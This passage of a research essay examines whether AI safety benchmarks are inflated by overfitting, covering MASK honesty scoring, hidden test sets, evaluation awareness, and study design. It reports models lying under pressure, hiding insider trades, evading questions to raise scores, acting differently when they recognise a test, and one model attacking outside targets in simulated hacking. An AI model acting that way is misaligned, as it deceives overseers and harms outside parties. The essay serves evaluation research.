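2. In separate conversations without any such pressure, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact. The test puts the question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. The consistent answer counts as the model's belief.
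3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each reply asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

The table shows how this scoring would treat some possible replies about the poverty rate.

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Result for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest |
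| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | Lie |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Honest |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Yes | Evasive, not a lie |
| Inconsistent answers | Below 5% | No clear belief | Not a lie |

Ren and colleagues judged 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic results 86.4% of the time. Among early 2025 models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie slightly more often, so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain a rising MASK score.

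Memorising facts wouldn't help a model on MASK, because a lie is by definition a statement that contradicts what the model believes. A developer could still overfit to MASK by training the model to recognise the test's typical situations, such as a public-relations assistant having to explain an awkward statistic.

A model can also raise its headline score by evading questions, just as it can raise its refusal rate by refusing everything. The score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so a model that avoided every question would get 100%. This matters in practice because no model in the study was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%, so in at least 27% it must have been evasive or had no clear belief. Like blanket refusal, greater evasiveness would raise the score on old and new examples alike.

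General instructions can also raise the score. When Ren and colleagues told two Llama 2 models to be honest and truthful, honesty scores rose by 12.2 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. The instruction was not specific to the test's examples, so the gains would probably also appear on new ones.

### Public and hidden halves

MASK was released with 1,000 public examples and another 500 kept private "to track potential overfitting". Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the test, says both sets came from the same collection process and are balanced across the same categories. That makes the private set close to an ideal held-out set. It also avoids the main weakness of Retro-Misconceptions, whose questions were written years later to imitate someone else's.

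Ren and colleagues report results for all 1,500 examples together, and the leaderboard uses only the private ones, so neither source gives both a public and a private score for the same model. Combining the leaderboard's scores with public ones from elsewhere would be risky, because scoring rules vary. For example, a guide to a British government version of the test, also titled *MASK*, offers two ways of handling unclear replies. The tolerant rule, which matches the original, can still count a model as having a belief if one of its neutral answers is unclear. The strict rule excludes an example from the scoring if even one answer is unclear. The choice of rule alone could explain a difference between two published scores.

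Even with identical scoring, comparing the 1,000 public examples with the 500 private ones could reveal only fairly large effects. Chance alone can produce a gap of about 5 points for a model that lies in 45% of cases, and about 3 points for one that lies in 10%.

A gap larger than that would still need careful interpretation, as a test from another field shows. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) measures how well models use software tools and has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Nearly every model does better on the public tasks, and only Kimi K2.5 does slightly worse. The average gap is 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. *MCP-Atlas* does not call this memorisation. All the models take the same two sets of tasks, so if the public set were slightly easier, almost all of them would do better on it. The differences between companies are harder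 to explain that way, but each company has only a few models in the comparison.

Ren and colleagues could show how much easier MASK's public examples were than its private ones to begin with. They tested 30 models for the paper that accompanied the honesty benchmark's release, when the 1,000 public examples were as new to those models as the 500 private ones. Publishing each model's public and private scores separately would give a baseline for later models, as pre-publication scores do for the reasoning benchmark GIM.

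## What does exposure to a published test do to a model's behaviour?

A model can behave differently on a well-known test even if no developer has tuned it to that test. The exact prompt may have been in its training data. The model may also react to the format, such as a multiple-choice question or a blunt one-sentence request, or to signs that it is being tested, such as a fictional company whose secrets are suspiciously easy to find. Any of these can raise or lower a safety score.

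### One published prompt and 200 rewordings

Libert and Henselmans (2026) argue in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* that publishing a safety prompt can have the opposite of the effect usually feared, which is that a model will memorise the right response and look safer than it is. They studied a scenario, released by another team in November 2023, that puts an AI assistant under pressure to trade illegally on inside information. The right response is to refuse, but in the original study GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid the reason for it.

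Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 variants with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each prompt 100 times on each model and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model made the trade. The full article, the Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes these patterns:

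| Model | Much shorter variants | Published prompt | Variants of similar length | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Lower | Typical for its length | Typical for their length | Higher |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 | Lower | High | High | Lower |
| Qwen 3 | About 0% | About 31% | Similar to the published prompt | Very low |
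| Llama 3.3 | Close to 0% | Over 85% | Lower on average, but variable | Lower on average, but variable |

Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 therefore look *less* safe on the published prompt than on many rewordings of it. If a whole suite behaved like this, its adaptivity gap would be negative, and refusal rates would rise on a fresh replication. In a mixed suite, such failures could hide inflated refusals on other prompts by offsetting them.

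Libert and Henselmans suspect that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were trained on the prompt and became oversensitive to it. This is possible because the published material describes GPT-4 making the trade, and a model trained on that material might learn to continue the story in the same way. But there are good reasons to doubt that exposure caused the peak.

Claude Haiku 3 shows a peak too, although its training data should predate the prompt. Libert and Henselmans suggest this is because the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to be unusually good at eliciting violations. This would also explain the peaks in the newer models. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that make models misbehave, and most changes to an unusually effective prompt will make it less effective, whether or not a model has seen the original.

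Qwen 3's violation rate was also about as high on unpublished variants of similar length. A model that recognised the exact text should have reacted more strongly to the published version. Llama 3.3 did, but its results varied so much between variants that one high score is weak evidence of recognition. An earlier Aithos study, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), found that superficial rewording of an insider-trading scenario could raise three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%, so differences of this size can evidently occur without exposure.

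The training dates are also uncertain, since some are community estimates. The scenario's published data included a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter a file out of training data, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they filtered it out.

The biggest limitation is that there is only one published prompt. A hundred runs are enough to estimate Qwen 3's violation rate on that prompt to within about nine points, but they still provide a sample of only one for comparing published prompts with unpublished ones.

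### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model can recognise the general look of a test without having read any of its prompts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied this in 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To measure detection, they had each model judge whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from a test or from real use. The table summarises this experiment and the other seven. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

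| Experiment | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell test transcripts from real chats | 37 | 24 beat chance; best AUC 0.714 |
| Answer the same request framed as real or as hypothetical | 1 | Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical framing |
| Answer HarmBench requests under four added framings | 35 | 21 of 140 changes in compliance were statistically significant |
| Judge whether developers are overseeing the model, after a neutral rewording | 36 | 13 became significantly less accurate |
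| Judge transcripts after a notice that a test is under way | 35 | AUC fell for 21 and rose for 14 |
| Tell tests from real use when the format gives no clue | 32 | Best AUC 0.622 |
| Find the distinction in a model's activations, then alter it | 35 for finding it, fewer for altering it | Best AUC 0.860; altering it changed HarmBench results |
| Look for individual features that encode the distinction | 1 | Most of the features tracked formatting |

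Detection was moderate. The best model, Qwen3 14B, scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.789) and human judges (0.819). Training a base model to follow instructions raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, whereas a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Ordinary assistant training can therefore produce this ability without anyone intending it.

The HarmBench experiment bears most directly on refusal scores. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of 200 harmful requests as originally written, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the models were refusing because they detected a test, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance, but it lowered compliance the most. Both statements may have made the request seem more serious. The other two framings left the average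 at 18.1%, although calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 points.

Grading the replies with a language model revealed 21 significant changes, but a keyword search revealed only one, so researchers who relied on keywords would have concluded that framing hardly matters.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in real use. Compliance dropped after a grader was mentioned, which fits that conclusion, but several of their other results fit it poorly. The hypothetical framing, which is arguably closer to a test than to real use, made a version of DeepSeek-R1 refuse less often. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and the compliance rate hardly changed.

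They also steered Llama 3.1 8B by altering its activations directly. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised attack success on HarmBench by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. A random push of the same strength lowered it by 2.5 points. Across the models, those better at spotting tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (a rank correlation of −0.79). In these open models, recognising a test is as likely to lower a safety score as to raise it.

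Much of the apparent detection was a reaction to format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that paired each of two formats (benchmark-style and casual) with each of two purposes (testing and real use). Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models labelled nearly all benchmark-style prompts as tests, so they were right on more than 90% of the test prompts in that format but almost none of the real-use ones. Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, did best on these prompts, although models of that size had been close to chance on the transcripts.

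### What developers report about their strongest models

The most capable models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and how often they do so depends heavily on the test. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which includes results from the outside evaluator Apollo Research.

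| Model | Setting | Runs with such statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour | About 6 |
| Various models | Real coding tasks by OpenAI employees | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated continuations of such tasks | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated continuations of such tasks | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | 27.7 |
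| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6 |

A high rate of test recognition doesn't show that recognition changed the result. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so these mentions don't explain Astra's better score. Apollo, however, did not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model mentioned testing so often and the testing period was short.

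Models can also detect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 reports findings from a tool that translates a model's internal activations into English. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a user who had become dependent on it for many months, and it behaved well. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example".

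In other transcripts, the tool indicated that the model had interpreted the situation as a fake designed to test whether it would refuse, but the model complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

Researchers can test more directly whether recognising a test matters by suppressing that recognition. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to being tested, subtract it, and run the same scenarios again. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of tests during post-training, and that suppressing this awareness sometimes increased misaligned responses. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them, but probably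 not most of it. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, notes that the model also improved on tests it had no way to distinguish from real use.

The result closest to a refusal test concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in its *System Card* (April 2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on that document, reports that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model showed less misalignment than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more resistant to misuse than it is, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement over Opus 4.6.

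Steering can disturb a model in other ways too, so the random push in Nayan and colleagues' experiment is a useful comparison. Steering away from "evaluation" made Llama 3.1 8B safer but Mythos Preview less safe, so findings from one model may not apply to another.

Anthropic judged that test awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI has written more generally that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

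That influence can make a model look more dangerous as well as less. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the test overstates the danger. The institute didn't assume that Astra would attack only in those cases, because other companies' models had attacked a real environment after wrongly concluding that parts of it were simulated.

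### Why new prompts in the old style would miss it

Adaptive overfitting requires someone to choose or adjust a model in response to its test scores, so recognising a test is not enough by itself. A reaction to the exact text of a prompt is contamination, and a reaction to the format or to signs of a test is a failure of construct validity. OpenAI suggests that evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like contaminated ones. That is sensible advice about how far to trust the scores, but the two problems need different remedies. New prompts fix contamination, but the model will still recognise a test if the new prompts look like one.

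Choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores can turn this recognition into adaptive overfitting. Suppose a developer compares several versions on AdvBench and keeps the one that refuses most. If that version refuses more only when a request looks like a benchmark item, the developer has used earlier test scores to choose a model whose score is inflated. A fresh replication in the same style would not reveal the inflation.

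The invented refusal rates below illustrate the problem.

| Requests | In the old test's style (%) | In the style of real messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 98 | 90 |
| New | 95 | 87 |

A replication that uses new requests in the old style finds a gap of 3 points, from 98 to 95. It can't detect the further 8 points that the model loses when the same new requests are written to look like real messages. A test that changes both the requests and the style finds a drop of 11 points, from 98 to 87, but can't show how much of it is due to each change. Some of the 8 points may be lost because a casual style makes the harm harder to notice, rather than because the model recognises a test.

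Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a suite that placed models in extreme situations, such as an opportunity to commit blackmail. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. The model often said that it was being tested, and the suite consisted of many similar variants of three basic scenarios. Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other variants even when it didn't say so, which means that writing more of them would not have helped.

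Prompts based on real use are harder to recognise as tests, though how much harder depends on the measure. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared its audit scenarios with real coding sessions. Measurements of the model's activations easily distinguished fully invented scenarios from real sessions, but not scenarios built from real sessions. When researchers asked the model how realistic each transcript was, it could partly identify the scenarios built from real sessions too. Anthropic also notes that some high-stakes situations may have no real session to build on.

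Refusal tests have less of this difficulty, because companies can base new prompts on the harmful requests that users send them. OpenAI already does this in its Production Benchmarks. A faithful replication of AdvBench couldn't, because it has to keep the blunt style that makes the original easy to recognise.

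## What do hidden test sets show, and what experiment would decide the question?

Hidden prompts are the cleanest check on adaptive overfitting if they are randomly drawn from the same pool as the public ones. MASK's 500 private examples come close to meeting this condition. AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, has 12,000 hidden prompts.

### AILuminate's two halves

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a collection of 24,000 English prompts that three contracted suppliers wrote. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation. Some imitate a user who asks for harmful help outright, and others a user who offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard:

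- The practice set is for developers. A tenth of it is public, and developers can request the rest.
- The official set is confidential, and MLCommons uses it to grade models.

MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can move into the official set and monitor for signs of overfitting.

This split is the closest thing refusal testing has to Kaggle's public and private scores. A model tuned on the practice prompts should break MLCommons's rules more often on the official prompts. If the true violation rate is around 2%, two sets of this size could reveal a gap of about half a percentage point. But Ghosh and colleagues don't compare the halves. They leave model results out of the paper because MLCommons may update them on its website, and MLCommons bases its grades on the official set alone.

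Any comparison of the halves would have to account for the judge's errors. MLCommons scores replies with a group of language models, some of which it trained on replies to practice prompts, so the judge may make fewer mistakes on that half. It errs mostly by calling safe replies violations, so fewer mistakes would lower the violation rate on the practice prompts, as overfitting would. The suppliers could also write several variants of one idea, and variants that landed in both halves would hide part of any gap caused by overfitting, as near-copies would in a split of AdvBench.

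MLCommons takes other precautions that AdvBench and HarmBench lack. It reports five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and developers learn much less from a grade than from an exact score. Its rules forbid developers from studying the hazard topics and training a model to refuse them selectively, and it can ban offenders permanently. A small gap on AILuminate would therefore be weak evidence about suites that developers can run as often as they like.

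### Replacing prompts that no longer separate models

In 2026, MLCommons announced a plan to continuously renew AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons will use item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT, to measure how well each prompt still distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. A reserve prompt can replace one that is no longer informative because nearly every model handles it well or because it duplicates another. MLCommons will then recheck the balance of topics and difficulty and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

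Rotating out the prompts that every model handles well should keep the benchmark useful, but it will make adaptive overfitting harder to measure, because those prompts include any that developers have overfitted to. Their replacements are likely to be harder, so scores could fall after a rotation because of the change in difficulty alone. MLCommons could preserve the comparison by keeping a fixed random sample of the original reserve and running it alongside the original practice prompts every year or two.

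### A test that neither side can read

Hidden prompts don't stay hidden for long if evaluators have to send them to the company whose model they are testing. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a trial of a way around this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method, which relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company running it can't read the contents:

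1. One side starts the enclave, and its chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its prompts, each over an encrypted connection.
4. Both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test, and only the agreed recipients get the results.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. An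 earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

The trial did not measure adaptive overfitting. Trask and colleagues give no scores and don't say how many prompts AVERI used. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the trial, gives no results either. To measure adaptive overfitting, AVERI would have needed to run practice prompts through the same enclave as the reserve prompts and compare the two violation rates. That would take little extra computing, since Trask and colleagues put the overhead of encryption below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

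The protection also depends partly on trusting Google. Google's own services verified the enclave's fingerprint, and some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The enclave makes an accidental leak into training data, probably the greater danger, much less likely, but it doesn't yet rule out a deliberate one.

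Some developers have both a public and a private score but publish only a combination. Google DeepMind (2025) calculates the headline score of its FACTS suite, a set of factuality tests, as the average accuracy on the public and private sets. A model that gets 80% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones therefore has the same headline score as a model that gets 75% on both. Developers could report the two scores separately without running any more tests.

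### What secrecy costs

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose hiding a benchmark's prompts, answer key and scoring rule, but publishing the trait it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works this way, but they think AI tests need stricter secrecy because a company can log every prompt that reaches its model, while a student remembers few exam questions. They also cite economic models in which people have less reason to game a measure when they don't know exactly how they will be judged, though they concede that such results depend on the models' assumptions.

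The main objection to hidden tests is that outsiders can't check them, reproduce their results or find out why a model failed. If Young had hidden the new prompts for guard models, outsiders couldn't have noticed that some of the "harmful" ones, such as the request for a late refund, look harmless.

Secrecy also makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers and ranks models on private tests. If the training data resembles the test data, Scale AI's clients gain an advantage that outsiders can't see. The concern is milder for AILuminate, whose sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results.

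Critics who favour full openness would rather keep adding new public items than hide any, while some evaluators would hide even the benchmark's design. Publishing the design lets outsiders judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, also asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust their results. But publishing the design alone doesn't let outsiders catch a mislabelled prompt, and it tells developers what style of prompt to expect. AILuminate publishes a tenth of its prompts, which is a reasonable compromise because 1,200 examples are enough to find common flaws.

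MLCommons hides the judge that scores replies so that developers can't build it into their products as a filter and get a perfect score. But this also makes overfitting harder to study, because researchers who write new prompts can't score the replies in the original way and would need MLCommons to do it for them.

### A study that could decide the question

AILuminate's halves could show whether developers have overfitted to AILuminate. AdvBench, HarmBench and the other old suites have no hidden half, so measuring overfitting on them requires new prompts, as it did for ImageNet. A convincing study would have seven steps:

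1. Choose an old, heavily used suite and write new harmful prompts by its original recipe, with the same mix of topics and the same treatment of borderline requests. Nobody selects prompts because they defeat existing models.
2. Add old and new harmless prompts that match each other in the same way.
3. Check that people and classifiers can't tell old prompts from new ones, and that people who don't know which are which rate them as equally harmful and equally disguised.
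4. Run a panel of at least 30 models on both sets under identical settings, including some models from before the suite's release.
5. Have a single judge score every reply without knowing which set the prompt came from, and have people check a random sample from each set.
6. Register the analysis publicly before collecting any scores.
7. Train several versions of one model that differ only in how their developers used the old suite.

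The check on difficulty is the weakest step. For GSM1k, people could be timed solving old and new arithmetic problems, but a harmful request has no solution to time. Raters can judge how dangerous a request is and how openly it is worded, but these ratings don't measure exactly how difficult the request is for a model. Older models are not much help because many of those from before AdvBench had little or no refusal training, so they would be as uninformative as GPT-2 was on GSM8K. The specially trained models in the last step provide a better control.

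The registered analysis could fit one equation to the whole panel:

probit(new score) = a + b × probit(old score) + c × exposure

The constant *a* captures any overall difference in difficulty, and *b* is the slope that Recht and colleagues examined for ImageNet. Exposure could be 1 for models whose developers are known to have tuned against the suite and 0 for the rest. A negative *c* means exposed models do worse on new prompts than other models with the same score on the old ones. The analysis should also include the mean drop, because overfitting that affected every model equally would leave *b* and *c* unchanged. Exposure is hard to establish for closed models, so the estimate of *c* would depend mostly on open models with published training recipes, such as Tülu 3.

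Registering predictions in advance matters because researchers can analyse such data in many ways. The post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a study of whether scaffolding, the software that divides a task among several calls to a model, changes safety scores. The study included 62,808 observations of six models, and three of its five registered predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong. The researcher credits registration with preventing quiet changes to the hypotheses afterwards.

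### Counting more than refusals

The refusal rate shouldn't be the only score in such a study, because it doesn't measure how dangerous a model's answers are. Two models could each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, but the first might answer the other ten with general information that helps nobody commit a crime, while the second gives working instructions.

AILuminate avoids this by judging whether a reply enables, encourages or endorses harm. A model may describe a crime, or write a scene in which one bank robber urges another on, without breaking the rules. A model can therefore refuse fewer new prompts than old ones without being less safe. If it refuses 98% of old prompts and 90% of new ones, but 1% of its replies are harmful on both, it has answered more of the new prompts safely.

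A model that refused every request would still earn AILuminate's top grade, so the study needs at least two rates for each model on each set: the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply, and the share of harmless requests that get no useful answer. If only the first rate is higher on new prompts, the old suite made the model look safer than it is. If only the second is higher, developers may have tuned the model to the old suite's harmless prompts.

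### Noise from judges and formats

Judges disagree most about individual replies near the boundary between safe and harmful. MLCommons cites a 2026 study by Messing in which such disagreement accounted for 44% to 61% of measurement variance in safety evaluation, depending on the judges' quality. Ghosh and colleagues also consider the judge the largest source of error in AILuminate's scores.

Even a fairly accurate judge can hide much of a gap. If a judge misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, a model with a true violation rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 3.8%, and a model with a true rate of 4% appears to have 5.5%. Most of the first model's apparent violations are false alarms. These errors distort the comparison further if the judge is more accurate on one set than the other, so human reviewers need to check a sample from both.

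Bugs can distort results more than disagreement does. In the scaffolding study, an error in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a false gap of 48 points. The scores looked normal, and the researcher found the error only by reading individual replies. Judging refusals by keyword would have created or reversed five findings, because it flagged long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. The post also includes a joint exercise in which government institutes in the US, Britain and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted the answers and how long they let the replies run.

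The format of the answer matters too. The scaffolding researcher gave the same questions to models in multiple-choice form and as open questions:

| Test | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0 | 99.2 | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
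| Recall of facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Higher scores are better in every row. If the marking of open questions were simply more lenient, scores on the last two tests should have risen too. Whatever the reason, changing the format moved the three safety scores by 6 to 20 points, as much as many of the drops researchers have attributed to overfitting. A replication can compare new results with published ones only if it reproduces the format exactly, and rerunning every model on the old prompts is safer.

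The post also reports that no combined safety score from its four benchmarks had any measurable reliability. The data don't support so strong a claim, because the confidence interval for reliability runs from 0 to 0.752, where 1 is perfect. The result is still a reason to analyse each suite separately instead of averaging several into one estimate of overfitting.

### How many prompts the study needs

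Strong models give harmful replies to only a few percent of plain requests, so a study has to detect small differences. Let p₁ be the violation rate on the old prompts and p₂ the rate on the new ones. The number of independent prompts needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 2% and 4%, this is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per set. The number rises quickly as models improve:

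| Violation rate on old prompts (%) | Violation rate on new prompts (%) | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 430 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,140 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,320 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 23,500 |

AdvBench and HarmBench each have less than half the number of prompts given in the second row. With the imperfect judge from the earlier example, distinguishing 2% from 4% would take about 2,240 prompts per set instead of 1,140.

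Researchers can write more new prompts, but they can't enlarge the old suite. If the old suite is AdvBench, with 520 prompts, they would need about 2,900 new ones to tell 2% from 4%. If the old suite has fewer than about 385 independent prompts, no number of new ones is enough, because the uncertainty in the old score is too large by itself. That rules out JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful prompts. It may also rule out AdvBench, since many of its prompts are near-copies of one another and its effective size could be well under 385.

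Showing that there is *no* meaningful gap takes even more prompts. A study with 100 prompts will usually find no significant difference because it is too small to detect one. The scaffolding study addressed this by preregistering a margin and testing whether the difference fell within it. If the true violation rate is 2% on both sets, a study needs about 3,360 prompts per set to show with 80% power that any gap is smaller than one percentage point. AILuminate's two halves are large enough, provided that variants of the same prompt don't reduce their effective size too much.

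### Near-perfect scores

Scores close to 100% make the slope harder to estimate, as well as the mean drop. On the probit scale, chance errors grow as scores approach the maximum. With 1,140 prompts, the standard error is 0.04 units for a model that handles half of them safely, 0.09 for one at 98%, and 0.28 for one at 99.9%. A perfect score has no finite value on this scale.

Errors of this size can look like adaptive overfitting. Models with lucky old scores tend to do worse on new prompts and unlucky ones better, so chance flattens the line even when nobody has tuned a model to the old suite. If most of a panel's true scores lie between 96.4% and 98.9%, the old suite has 520 prompts, and the models' errors are independent, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.8. The effect is smaller when models fail on the same prompts, because they then share much of their error, but a careless analysis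 could still report adaptive overfitting where there is none.

Fitting the equation to individual replies instead of overall scores accounts for this noise. Including models with weaker refusals also helps, by widening the panel's range. Neither remedy helps much when every model is almost perfect. AILuminate's Excellent grade requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 replies out of 12,000. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand would report about 12 violations for a model that had none.

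### Training models with and without the old prompts

A panel of existing models can show that exposed models lose more on new prompts, but their developers also differ in many other ways. Researchers could settle the cause by starting from one base model, giving every copy the same general safety training, and varying only the use of the old suite. The violation rates below are invented:

| Use of the old suite | Old prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | Gap (points) | Gap beyond the unexposed version (points) |
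|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Its prompts are in the training data | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Developers keep the best of 50 versions by old score | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Developers read the failures and write training examples to fix them | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The gap for the version with no exposure, 2 points here, measures how much harder the new prompts are. Any additional gap in the other versions comes from their exposure to the suite, through contamination in the second row and adaptive overfitting in the last two. The last row is the closest to how developers work and the most important to include, since Fregonara and colleagues' random search did not cover it. All three exposed versions also improve slightly on the new prompts, so part of their gain is real.

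This comparison needs far fewer prompts than the one between old and new scores because all the versions answer the same questions, so chance differences between the prompt sets largely cancel out. If exposure removes some of the unexposed version's failures, adds none, and changes nothing on new prompts, about 400 prompts per set are enough to detect a 2-point effect. The experiment would need several training runs of each kind, because changing only the random seed can shift the score by a point or two.

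The experiment would measure how much inflation a given kind of tuning can cause. Only the panel can provide evidence of how much tuning OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else has done. If reading the failures inflated the trained versions' scores by 2 points, and the most exposed models on the panel fell 2 points below the line, adaptive overfitting would be the most likely explanation. If only the trained versions showed an effect, developers probably tuned less than critics suspect, or in ways that carry over to new prompts.
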